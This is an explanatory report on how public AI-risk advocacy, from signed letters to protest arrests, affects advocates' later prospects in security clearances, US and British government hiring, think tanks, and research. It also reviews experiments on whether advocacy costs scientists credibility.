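# How a public record of AI risk advocacy affects later careers in policy and research

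## What an advocacy record is, and how it could help or hurt

AI risk advocacy is public work to persuade others that advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous and that governments or companies should act on the danger. Advocates' demands range from safety reports by AI companies to a complete halt in development. People who do this work often hope to move later into government, a think tank or research, and they are told both that a public record will hurt their job prospects and that it will build their reputation. An advocacy record is whatever a later employer can find of a person's advocacy, including posts, signatures, past employers, donations and arrests.

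Comparing advocates with everyone else will not settle which advice is right, because people choose to become advocates. Someone who spends evenings lobbying legislators was probably already more driven and more interested in policy than their classmates, and perhaps less willing to serve an administration they dislike. If advocates later do well in policy jobs, their drive may explain it rather than their advocacy record, and if few of them work in government, perhaps few applied.

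The failures are also hard to see. Employers rarely tell applicants why they were rejected, and someone rejected in the first round leaves no public trace, while someone who moves from a campaign to a senator's office has a public biography. Evidence about scientists who speak to the public has the same problem. *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage* cites a few personal accounts for the claim that universities punish them. One is by the physicist Sean Carroll, who had done public engagement work and failed to get tenure at a research university. He advised avoiding hobbies that look like academic work, because colleagues admire skydiving and cooking but see a popular book as time taken from science. He may well be right, but he is explaining his own rejection, and he has a large audience. Scientists without one are less likely to leave a public account.

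### The forms of advocacy

The mildest form of public advocacy is signing a letter. When OpenAI set out to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped organise a coalition letter describing the safeguards that the change would remove. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites the letter as an example. Writing an op-ed commits someone to an argument as well as a position, and testifying puts the argument before legislators on a permanent public record. Paid lobbyists advocate as a job. They meet lawmakers and their staff, negotiate over bills and assemble coalitions, and their employer's name then appears on their CV.

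Activism is the more confrontational part of advocacy. It includes street protests, boycotts and civil disobedience, which is deliberate, open law-breaking, usually at the risk of arrest. In October 2026, for example, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). The boundary between activism and other advocacy is loose. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics*, a call to action for researchers, counts petitioning as activism too.

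Arrests are recent and few. In August 2026, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, as Wilkins (2026) described in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The same month, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail after locking OpenAI's doors during a protest. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) put the sentence at 14 days. Her age matters because an arrest is less of a career risk for people with most of their career behind them than for students. Even a complete list of arrested protesters would therefore be a poor guide to how an arrest affects a 22-year-old. Most advocates stay well short of actions that could get them arrested. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*,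 noted a gap between the urgency of the movement's message and its openness to drastic measures.

More confrontational acts do not always expose a person to more risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Stay Safe in the Public Eye* (2026) offers a scoring table for scientists who worry about reprisals from a hostile government. A police record, however trivial, scores 2 points, as does criticising the government in newspapers, broadcasts or podcasts. Prominent attendance at a protest and criticism on social media each score 1. Personal circumstances count for more than any of these acts. A foreigner on a temporary visa with insecure employment scores 7 points, already "medium" risk, before saying anything in public. The weights are based on judgment rather than data on careers, but the ordering is sensible because an interview stays searchable for decades, while an employer may never learn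 that an applicant was in the crowd at a protest.

What the advocate says matters too. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, places public statements on a continuum between science and advocacy. In *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, he says that the influence of personal worldview, the uncertainty in the judgment, and the professional risk all tend to grow as a scientist moves towards advocacy. For AI, "this model found a security flaw in our test" sits near the science end, "present safety methods may fail on much stronger models" lies further along, and "governments should halt development" further still. The scale measures content, not tactics, so it doesn't distinguish between a demand made in a polite letter and the same demand made by a noisy crowd. Donner holds that the only wrong position is one that a scientist takes without reflection or that other people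 assign. The second is a problem for job applicants, because employers use a record largely to assign the applicant a position.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. sorts experts by how they affect a decision maker's choices. The pure scientist stays out of the decision. The science arbiter answers questions that science can address, ideally on a committee. The issue advocate narrows the choice, often to one preferred outcome, while the honest broker clarifies or widens it, much as a travel website lists flights without picking one. Pielke thinks open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but he scorns the "stealth issue advocate", who presents advocacy as if it were science.

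Jobs match these roles fairly well. A government office that tests AI models needs arbiters, a ministry's policy team needs brokers, and a campaign needs advocates. A record in one role doesn't show whether someone can fill another. Pielke's concept of the stealth advocate also suggests that a researcher who presents years of campaigning as neutral analysis invites worse suspicion than the campaigning itself would have raised.

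### The gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is anyone who decides on a hire or can block it. They want different things.

| Gatekeeper | What they control | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Government hiring manager | Posts for career civil servants, who get their jobs under merit rules and normally stay when administrations change | Can this person do the work, and serve whichever party wins? |
| White House vetter | Posts for political appointees, who normally leave with the administration that chose them | Will this person carry out the president's agenda, or embarrass the president? |
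| Clearance adjudicator | Security clearance, the permission to see classified information | Will this person keep secrets and follow rules? |
| Think tank director | Research posts and fellowships | Is the work sound, and will officials and funders trust it? |
| Academic committee | Posts, tenure and grants | Is the research good, and do the conclusions follow the evidence? |
| Head of an advocacy organisation | Campaigning, lobbying and communications posts | Can this person persuade people, and keep going after a defeat? |

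An application may have to pass several gatekeepers, in which case the most suspicious one decides. Colleagues are also gatekeepers, though they have no formal vote. For *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate scientists. Some felt that a mere suspicion of bias could derail a career, especially when it came from fellow scientists.

### How a record could change a decision

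The most direct worry is loyalty. A gatekeeper looks at the record to guess what the applicant will do when the job and the cause conflict. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury described this habit in listeners who stop asking whether an argument has merit and ask what type of person would make it. He disliked the results but thought the habit a necessary defence, because people in politics have reasons to hide what they want.

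The guess about motive can be favorable. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) explain that people see an act, infer a reason for it, and from the reason infer a lasting trait. They expected credibility to rise when an audience thinks a scientist wants to inform or serve the public, and to fall when it suspects self-promotion or politics. They made no firm prediction about a wish to persuade. Earlier research they review found that speakers can gain trust by arguing against their own interest. An engineer who gives up a well-paid job at an AI company to warn about its products therefore starts with more credibility than a campaigner whose salary depends on the warning.

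A gatekeeper can be sure of an applicant's loyalty and still doubt their judgment, usually calling them "alarmist" or a "doomer", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction. Whether a warning seems alarmist depends a good deal on what the gatekeeper already believes, and it is unusually hard to prove a gatekeeper wrong about catastrophic risk. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, draw on a theory by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in which speakers lose more credibility for contradicting their listeners when nobody can check the claim afterwards. Unlike a warning about next year's cyberattacks, a warning about extinction can't be usefully tested, so the person who gives it can look foolish for a whole career without having been wrong.

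An advocate's record depends partly on what other people do. A gatekeeper may judge applicants by their employer, funder or movement. In AI safety the movement is often effective altruism (EA), which seeks to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and whose members and donors built much of the field. Because AI safety is now politically contested in the United States, a fellowship funded by a donor the gatekeeper dislikes can count against someone who never campaigned for anything. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns scientists who take part in policymaking to expect scrutiny of their affiliations as well as their statements. Colleagues' mistakes can also hurt an advocate, and 80,000 Hours cautions that one badly run meeting with a lawmaker's staff can make other groups lose access or credibility.

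An advocacy record can also help an applicant by proving skill and commitment. Having helped to pass a bill is better evidence of communication skills than a claim on a CV. 80,000 Hours tells readers that advocacy experience often transfers between causes, so that a campaign on data privacy or animal welfare counts towards a job in AI. Three years of work on a campaign's salary show far more commitment than a signature, which takes a minute. However, the acts that best prove commitment to a cause are also the most likely to worry an employer with different goals.

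Contacts are the last mechanism, and they may matter more than all the others. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours would rather a newcomer meet 50 people in Washington than write 50 pages. Advocates who testify or lobby meet officials who may later be hiring, while those who join a blockade mostly meet other protesters. Contacts also weaken the other mechanisms, since a manager who has worked with an applicant on a bill has less need to guess from a list of signatures. Visibility may bring some of the same benefit without personal contact. Alabrese and colleagues cite studies in which scientists active on Twitter received more citations and did better on the academic job market, though being active on Twitter is a much broader category than campaigning.

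### A worked inference

In a hypothetical example, a government hiring manager worried about loyalty believes that 20% of applicants would put their own cause before the job. The manager also believes that 20% of those applicants have a protest record, compared with 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 would put their cause first, and 40 of them have a protest record. Of the other 800, 40 also have one. Half of the 80 applicants with a protest record would therefore put their cause first, so the manager's estimate for anyone with such a record rises from 20% to 50%.

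The manager's arithmetic is correct, but rejecting protesters would still exclude 40 people who would have done the job faithfully. Applicants without a protest record hardly benefit, since the estimate for them only drops from 20% to about 17%.

The result depends on the ratio of four and the starting suspicion, two numbers that the manager probably never wrote down. If a signed letter is only one and a half times as common among people who put their cause first, it raises the estimate from 20% to 27%, which few managers would notice. A vetter who already doubts half of all applicants goes from 50% to 80% on the same protest record. Two people reviewing the same file can therefore reason equally well and disagree about the hire.

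The same record helps when the applicant applies to an organisation that campaigns for their cause. Its director makes the same calculation as the hiring manager, but wants someone who would put the cause first, which is the trait the hiring manager fears. If 60% of the organisation's applicants would put the cause first, a protest record raises the director's estimate for this applicant to 86%.

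This has a limit, because directors of advocacy groups assess judgment as well as devotion. A group that depends on access to lawmakers may not want a lobbyist with a criminal conviction. 80,000 Hours, which is keen on advocacy careers, calls breaking the law for AI advocacy immoral and ineffective. Its guide also says that moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse. This could be because government gatekeepers penalise advocacy records, or simply because advocacy groups value people with experience inside a legislature, which the guide says they do.

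### Why honest advisers might keep quiet

Applicants can make the same calculation as managers, and some will adjust what they say. In *Political Correctness*, the economist Stephen Morris (2001) models the consequences mathematically. He begins with a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. The policymaker she advises would take that advice seriously. But racists give the same advice, so the policymaker would also think a little worse of her for giving it. She is therefore tempted to recommend a policy she believes is mistaken.

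In the model, an adviser receives a private signal about the world, either 0 or 1. The signal is correct with probability γ, which is between 1/2 and 1. She reports 0 or 1 to a decision maker, who acts on the report, sees the truth, and revises his opinion of her. They then repeat the process with a new question. With probability λ, the adviser is "good" and shares the decision maker's preferences. Otherwise she is "bad" and always wants him to act as if the answer were 1. Applied to AI, 1 means "the danger is serious", and the bad adviser wants strict regulation whatever the evidence.

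Suppose that good advisers report honestly. Bad advisers report 1 whenever they see 1, and with probability ν they also report 1 when they have seen 0. If an adviser warns of danger and the danger proves real, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she is good:

λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν])

After a correct warning, the probability that the adviser is good is always lower than λ, the probability before she spoke. Her reputation falls even though she told the truth and was right, because bad advisers warn more often than good ones do. Suppose a decision maker is 80% sure that his adviser is good, her signal is right three times in four, and bad advisers always warn. A correct warning lowers his confidence in her to 75%, and a false alarm lowers it to 50%. Reassurance raises it to 100%, even if disaster follows.

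The good adviser in the model cares about her reputation only because she wants to influence later decisions, which fairly describes an AI risk advocate who hopes to work in government. If the later decisions matter enough to her, she starts to report 0 when she has seen 1. Warnings then come even more disproportionately from bad advisers and do more damage to the reputation of whoever gives them, until bad advisers stop giving them too and reports carry no information. Morris proves that this outcome is certain only when the present decision is unimportant enough compared with future ones. An advocate therefore has little reason to hold back if she thinks this year's decisions about AI are the ones that count, but much more reason if she expects to have more influence in ten years.

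The model depends on conditions that AI policy only partly meets. The suspected bias has to run in one known direction, but an official may also suspect a reassuring adviser of favouring the AI companies. When biases in both directions are equally likely, advisers can still be honest in the version of Morris's model that allows only two possible reports. If they can express finer shades of opinion, their reports cluster in the middle. The adviser's information also has to be a matter of expert judgement that she can't prove. If she can prove what she saw, concern for her reputation encourages her to tell the truth, so a researcher with a repeatable test result has less to fear than one with a forecast. Some good advisers also like telling the truth, which makes honest advice more likely to reach the official.

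In Morris's model, gatekeepers can benefit from reading records in two ways. Biased advisers moderate their advice when they know that someone is keeping track, and gatekeepers learn whom to trust. But keeping records also leads to the loss of honest advice, and any of these three effects can be the largest.

Loury, whose essay Morris was formalising, compared the outcome to bad money driving out good, because moderates keep quiet for fear of being taken for zealots and leave the zealots to do the talking. This effect can reinforce itself. In the invented hiring manager example, suppose that half of the faithful applicants who would have protested decide that it is too risky. Protest is then eight times as common among applicants who put their cause first as among faithful ones, and the manager's estimate that a protester puts the cause first rises from 50% to 67%, which deters more faithful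 applicants. The process can also reverse. If protest instead became twice as common among faithful applicants and no more common among the others, the estimate would fall to 33%.

The evidence on how many scientists keep quiet is mixed. Many of the 128 scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues said they hesitate to share political views on social media, and as a group they expected a larger loss of credibility than occurred in the experiments. Yet when the same team analysed the Twitter posts of nearly 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022, they found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

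## What the rules on clearances, government jobs and think tanks say about past advocacy

Hardly any government rule directly penalizes past advocacy. Neither the American guidelines on security clearances nor the merit laws for American and British civil servants disqualify anyone for having argued in public that AI is dangerous. A few provisions bar people for serious crimes. Most of the others list what the person deciding should consider and leave the decision to that person's judgment, so the effect of an advocacy record depends mainly on how they weigh it.

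### The clearance guidelines

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as Directive 4, sets one standard for US security clearances, covering employees, contractors, consultants and grantees across the executive branch. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, a rule in effect since January 2018, extends that standard to the nuclear weapons laboratories. Failing one guideline can be enough for a denial. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00732*, Harvey (2026) applied the guidelines in July 2026 and denied a clearance over criminal conduct, even though the applicant had refuted the government's concerns about personal conduct.

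Adjudicators can grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States", and they resolve any doubt in favor of national security rather than the applicant. They must also consider the whole person, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why they did it and whether they are likely to do it again. An applicant who is denied has little recourse in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

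Few things absolutely bar a person from getting a clearance. Agencies can't clear anyone who unlawfully uses controlled drugs. For the most sensitive categories of information, they also need a special waiver to clear someone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year. Wynd Kaufmyn's 14-day sentence for locking OpenAI's doors is far below that threshold. Agencies examine everything else in an advocate's record, mostly under five of the thirteen guidelines.

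| Guideline | What in an advocate's record could raise a concern | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance | Support for sabotage or terrorism; sympathy with groups that use illegal means to influence government | Not knowing the group's unlawful aims, and leaving on learning of them; a brief academic interest; the passage of time |
| B: Foreign influence | Foreign colleagues or organisations that could pressure the applicant or divide their loyalty | Casual and infrequent contact; much stronger ties to the United States |
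| E: Personal conduct | Omissions on a form; leaks of an employer's secrets; disruptive behavior | Correcting an omission before anyone raises it; a minor, old or isolated offense |
| J: Criminal conduct | Arrests, or credible allegations without an arrest; a string of minor offenses | Time without a repeat; unusual circumstances; evidence of rehabilitation |
| L: Outside activities | Work, paid or voluntary, for organisations that publish on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology | A security office's finding that there is no conflict; giving up the activity |

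Guideline A covers more than its title suggests, including "association or sympathy" with people who use illegal means to influence federal, state or local government. Read literally, it applies to someone who joins a blockade meant to win an AI law, and also to someone who merely approves of the blockade. Adjudicators don't seem to read it that broadly very often. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rules on disputed clearances for defense contractors, had only two cases involving allegiance in 2023, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contractor Overcomes QAnon and Three-Percenter Concerns to Get Clearance*.

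Guideline L covers much of the AI policy field, since its wording fits both a job with a campaign and a fellowship at a think tank that writes about chip exports. But the activity is a concern only if it conflicts with the person's security duties, and quitting is one of the listed remedies. Guideline B matters to advocates because their movement is international. Adjudicators consider whether a country is known to target Americans for classified information, so an applicant will probably have more to explain about regular contact with researchers in Beijing than with researchers in London.

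A former AI company employee who leaked documents could have more trouble getting a clearance than a protester. Guideline E lists releasing proprietary information as a concern, along with breaking a written commitment that an employer made a condition of the job. Guideline K, on protected information, covers company secrets as well as government ones. Neither lists the public interest as a mitigating condition, although motive counts in the whole-person assessment. Quitting to warn the public is not a problem under these guidelines, though taking internal files when leaving may be.

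### What investigators ask and what they can look up

Most applicants have filled in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire for national security positions. (The White House budget office approved a successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in 2023.) Section 22 covers arrests, charges and convictions in the past seven years, with no time limit for some serious matters. Applicants generally have to list an arrest even if a court dismissed the charge. The questions in Section 29, on associations, concern terrorism, the violent overthrow of the government, and groups that use force to stop other people from exercising their rights. Applicants don't have to provide a list of political groups or causes in that section. Older Department of Defense interview guidelines, in Appendix F to Part 154 of its regulations, gave political beliefs "of a nonsubversive nature" as an example of an improper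 subject for questions.

An honest person can still lose a job over a narrow question, as the computer scientist Valerie Barr did. The National Science Foundation hired Barr as a program director in August 2013. In a background interview that November, Barr answered no when asked about involvement with groups that had committed violence against the government, according to Physics Today's *NSF researcher loses job over questions about 1980s activism* (2014). At 22, Barr had volunteered for two groups, a women's committee that opposed genocide and a movement that supported independence for Puerto Rico. Barr said in Gizmodo's *Scientist Fired for Her Political Activism in the 1980s* that the work consisted of handing out leaflets and baking cookies. Federal investigators tied both groups to a third, the May 19 Communist Organization, whose members took part in a 1981 robbery in which two police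 officers and a guard died.

Barr lost the job in 2014 after a suitability review, which tests whether someone is fit for federal employment and is separate from a clearance decision. The official ground was dishonesty about the groups, not membership of them. The Committee of Concerned Scientists protested to the foundation's director (*CCS Urges NSF to Re-examine Charge Against Professor*, 2014), and a fellow computer scientist, writing in Gustavus Adolphus College's *When a Professor Tries to Serve Her Nation* (2014), found Barr more credible than the anonymous investigator. The dispute was over whether Barr knew of the connection and hid it. A volunteer in a loose movement risks having an honest "no" treated as a lie, because an investigator may draw the movement's boundaries differently.

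The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), or Directive 5, also lets agencies collect an applicant's public posts once the applicant has signed a release. Agencies can choose whether to do so, according to the office's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016). "Public" includes anything available by subscription or purchase, so a paid newsletter counts. Investigators may not ask for passwords, make the applicant log in, send a friend request, or use a third party to get around privacy settings.

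The posts have to be relevant to one of the thirteen guidelines. A post saying "Governments should halt AI development" isn't relevant to any of them, but a call to sabotage government computers is clearly relevant to allegiance. Investigators must make serious efforts to check that a damaging post concerns the applicant, and an agency can't reject anyone solely on unverified material. These protections apply only to clearance investigations, so Directive 5 doesn't restrict a hiring manager or White House vetter who searches for the applicant's name online.

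### A protest arrest, step by step

Suppose police arrested an applicant at 22 for refusing to leave an AI company's lobby, and a court later dismissed the charge. The applicant is now 27 and wants a job that needs a clearance. The arrest happened within the past seven years, so it goes on the form. Leaving it off on purpose would be a worse problem than the arrest, because deliberate omission is itself a concern under Guideline E.

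Under Guideline J, which covers criminal conduct, the dismissal helps the protester less than they might hope, because evidence of such conduct counts whether or not anyone brought charges. A 2026 decision of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals considered an applicant's 1998 arrest for drunk driving at age 17, even though the charge had been dismissed. The protester can point to five years without incident, their youth at the time and the triviality of the offense, and the guidelines recognise all three as mitigating.

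The adjudicator will then consider whether the applicant might break the law again. This is a harder question for someone who committed civil disobedience than for a drunk driver, who can call the offense a mistake. Someone who broke the law on principle may still hold the principle, and the sincerity that makes the motive respectable also makes a repeat more likely. Applicants can answer fairly easily if they can truthfully say that they now work through legislation, but those who would do it again will struggle to answer, and lying won't solve the problem.

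The clearance lawyer Sean Bigley told Government Executive (2020) that no clearance holder should worry about losing a clearance for peaceful assembly. He excluded violence, looting, breaking a curfew and staying after police have declared an assembly unlawful, so even a peaceful sit-in can fall outside his assurance.

An acquittal may also come too late to save a job or a clearance. A judge acquitted Matthew Martin, a defense contractor, of charges over the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, but his employer had already fired him. The acquittal did not get him back his job or, as far as anyone could tell, his clearance, which may have gone into a status called "loss of jurisdiction" after he lost the job, according to ClearanceJobs' *Defense Contractor Involved in Capitol Riots Seeks to Get His Clearance* (2022).

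### Political expression without an arrest

In *ISCR Case No. 22-00849*, Loughran (2023) ruled in favor of the applicant, a 54-year-old defense contractor working on an overseas base. The case arose from two bumper stickers he had bought on eBay and put on his car. One carried the symbol of the Three Percenters, a militia movement, and the other the symbol of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers. A servicemember reported the car a week after the Capitol riot.

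Military criminal investigators looked at the report for two days and declined to open a case. They reasoned that neither the Three Percenters nor QAnon was an organised group or a designated terrorist organisation, and that displaying a sticker did not make someone a threat. A military officer then carried out a separate administrative investigation, which found that the contractor had visited QAnon websites on a government computer and emailed QAnon material to three federal employees. The contractor told investigators that he saw the Three Percenters as patriots defending the Constitution, and that the QAnon sticker was meant to make people curious. Colleagues described him as quiet and friendly, and nobody had heard him call for overthrowing the government.

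He lost his job in 2021, and the base barred him for ten years, as ClearanceJobs noted. In February 2023 the Defense Department formally objected under the guidelines on allegiance, personal conduct and use of information technology. The judge found that he had mitigated all three concerns and granted the clearance that October, more than two and a half years after someone reported the stickers.

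The result should reassure most AI advocates. The contractor got a clearance despite a QAnon sticker and misuse of a work computer, so a signature on an open letter about AI should not be hard to explain. The government's own evidence included an FBI caution that "mere advocacy of political or social positions" may not be extremism and may be constitutionally protected. But the contractor still had to find another job and fight for the clearance, and many employers would rather hire someone whose clearance won't require a hearing.

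The contractor objected to government reports written after his conduct, but the judge admitted them, noting that they did not necessarily reflect what he had known at the time. If an AI protest group turned violent in 2028, an investigator could therefore cite that violence in the case of someone who left in 2026. The mitigating conditions in Guideline A would help a member who had not known of the group's unlawful aims and cut ties on learning of them.

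Donations can raise similar questions. In *ISCR Case No. 15-04903* (Matchinski, 2017), the applicant had to explain donations to a charity that the tax authorities recognised but the Muslim Brotherhood had established. Congress was considering in 2017 whether to designate the Brotherhood a terrorist group. The applicant had stopped giving in 2013, when the charity ended its involvement in a local youth program. This is very different from funding AI safety research, but it shows that a judge can examine a lawful donation.

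### The Oppenheimer case

Clearance officials have held policy advice against someone before. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, advised the government in 1949 against a crash program to develop the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, citing both that opposition and his past associations with Communists. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the majority gave his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason.

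The commissioners voted four to one in June 1954 to uphold the result. Their majority opinion cited Oppenheimer's associations and character defects, including false statements to security officers, and no longer relied on his position on the hydrogen bomb. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

Directive 4 allows a clearance to be denied over associations or lack of candor, the grounds on which the commissioners finally relied, but not over advice against a weapon. An official who resented an AI expert's advice could still look for a reason in the expert's associations or candor, and would only need to find grounds for doubt.

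### Government jobs in the United States

Federal law protects applicants for career posts fairly well on paper. Officials may not discriminate against them for their political affiliation, or for conduct that doesn't affect anyone's performance at work, though they may consider a criminal conviction. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution also forbids considering party affiliation when hiring for ordinary government jobs. AI risk advocacy is not a party affiliation, so a rejected advocate would probably have a stronger case under the rule on conduct. But a manager could argue that the advocacy was relevant to the job, because someone who has spent three years demanding a halt to AI development might struggle to test AI models impartially.

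The one firm bar for activists is that a felony conviction for an offense connected with a riot or civil disorder makes a person ineligible for any federal job for five years. A misdemeanor conviction for trespassing at a sit-in does not trigger it.

Political appointees have almost none of this protection. The statute exempts confidential and policy-making positions from its list of forbidden hiring practices, and the White House can reject a candidate over a single old online post or choose one because of their advocacy. Vetters have no duty to treat candidates consistently, so the disputes over particular AI officials are a poor guide to the rules.

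The second Trump administration has moved some career jobs closer to this model. President Trump revived a category now called Schedule Policy/Career by executive order in January 2025, and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule in February 2026. The agency expected the rule to cover about 50,000 career posts that influence policy. People in those posts lose most of their rights to appeal a dismissal. Under the order, they must carry out the administration's policies faithfully, though they need not support the president personally. Hiring is still formally based on merit, so an AI advocate would face more risk after being hired than during hiring, because a manager who doubted their loyalty could dismiss them far more easily than before.

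The Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 added short essay questions to applications for most professional federal jobs. One asked applicants to choose one or two of the president's executive orders or policy priorities that mattered to them and explain how they would advance them. The personnel agency later said that leaving the question blank would not disqualify anyone. Three unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question was an unconstitutional loyalty test. The question also creates a practical problem for applicants with a public record on AI, because a hiring manager can easily find an op-ed attacking an order that the applicant now praises.

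The Hatch Act, the 1939 law on political activity by federal employees, doesn't apply to anything a person did before joining the government. It restricts activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan candidate or a partisan group. Employees may not campaign on duty, use their office to influence an election, or raise money for candidates, and staff at some agencies, including the FBI and CIA, face tighter limits. The Act allows employees to argue for AI regulation in their own time if they keep parties and candidates out of it, though other ethics and agency rules still apply.

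Ethics rules matter more for someone who comes straight from an advocacy group. For a year after leaving an employer, a new official should normally stay out of specific cases in which that employer is a party, unless the agency authorises them to take part. The same restriction applies to people who come from AI companies. A small office that deals with the former employer every week might therefore prefer a candidate who can work on everything from the start.

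### Britain

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to recruit on merit after fair and open competition. Officials must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires them to serve governments of different parties equally well and not let their own political views determine their advice. The code applies to staff of the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department and tests advanced models. An applicant who has campaigned for strict AI laws doesn't break the code by applying, but should expect an interviewer to ask how they would help a minister who wanted looser ones.

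British limits on officials' speech go further than the Hatch Act. Under the Civil Service Management Code, political activity includes speaking or writing in public on matters of national political controversy. Senior officials may not do this at national level, and many others need permission. A British official could be forbidden to publish an op-ed calling on Parliament to halt AI development, while an American official might be free to publish a similar one at the weekend. A campaigner who joins the civil service may therefore have to stop campaigning, even if recruiters did not object to their past advocacy.

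Security vetting is a separate step. British policy excludes people from the most sensitive work if they have been involved in espionage, terrorism or sabotage, or in actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means". "Political" here refers to attempts to undermine democracy, so it does not cover lobbying Parliament for a law, which is part of the democratic process. Vetting officers still have broad discretion in judging a person's honesty and reliability.

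Britain's best-known dispute over officials searching for people's opinions involved outside speakers rather than job applicants. The Cabinet Office had issued guidance telling departments to check speakers' social media, including for criticism of the government. In 2023 officials withdrew an invitation for Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons expert, to speak at a specialist conference. They told him that they had found posts critical of government officials and policy, and that the decision did not reflect on his technical knowledge. He brought a legal challenge, the government apologised, and the Cabinet Office withdrew the guidance.

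Kaszeta could challenge the decision only because an official had put the reason in writing, which few rejected speakers or applicants can expect. The written guidance to look for critics has been withdrawn, but an organiser can still search for a speaker's name and quietly invite someone else.

### Think tanks

Think tanks are private employers with wide freedom to hire people for their opinions. Washington, D.C.'s Human Rights Act forbids discrimination over political affiliation, but it defines that as belonging to or endorsing a party, so it doesn't cover views on AI.

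Think tanks' published rules mostly concern the organisation's present conduct. Many American think tanks are tax-exempt charities, which may not take part in election campaigns or make lobbying a substantial part of their work. Nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying merely because it reaches a conclusion about a bill. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works on defense and AI, goes further than the tax law. Its statement on intellectual independence rules out all lobbying and advocacy on behalf of outside interests. The center takes no institutional positions, and its publications represent only their authors' views.

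That statement does not exclude former lobbyists. Someone who lobbied for an AI bill last year could join the center this year and write a report in favor of the same policy, but could not keep lobbying for it as an employee. The director would still have to decide whether readers would trust the report, and the statement doesn't cover that.

Other think tanks, such as the conservative Heritage Foundation, expect their staff to speak with one voice on policy. An op-ed that contradicts Heritage's position on AI is a problem for someone applying there, but at least officially it would not be one at a think tank without institutional positions.

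## Experiments on the credibility of scientists who advocate

The rules leave so much to individual judgment that an advocate's prospects depend on how people react to an advocacy record. Researchers have studied those reactions with vignette experiments, in which people rate invented profiles that are meant to differ only in the feature being tested. Because advocacy is assigned to the profiles at random, the results aren't skewed by other differences between scientists who choose to advocate and those who don't. But the raters are nearly always members of the public, and the scientists they rate are mostly climate scientists.

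In these experiments, mild advocacy does little or no damage to a scientist's credibility. Arrests and partisan posts do more, though how much depends heavily on whom the researchers compare the advocate with.

### Recommending a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014. Participants read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. The experiment had 1,235 participants, and the biography described Wilson as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist of a local television station, according to IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn’t Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change*.

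The team wrote six versions of the post. In the most neutral, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had reached 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, or argued for limiting emissions from coal plants. His credibility was about the same in all of these. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Trust in scientists as a group hardly changed.

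Kotcher's team suspected that what a scientist advocates matters more than the act of advocating, because a demand to limit coal emissions is about as specific as a demand for nuclear plants. The experiment was a mild test, however, since participants saw only Wilson's own summary of the interview and rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Wilson was also an older white man, which fits the stereotype of a scientist and may have given him more latitude. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Donner, in a commentary published with the study, welcomed the result but said it should "not be mistaken as a green light" to speak without considering the repercussions.

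In late 2015 Beall, Kotcher and colleagues tested whether the effect of advocacy on a scientist's credibility depends on the issue. They showed 2,453 American adults an extract from an op-ed by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson either only described the danger, also made an uncontroversial proposal, or also made a controversial one. Participants then rated him on nine traits, such as honesty and expertise, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 8.

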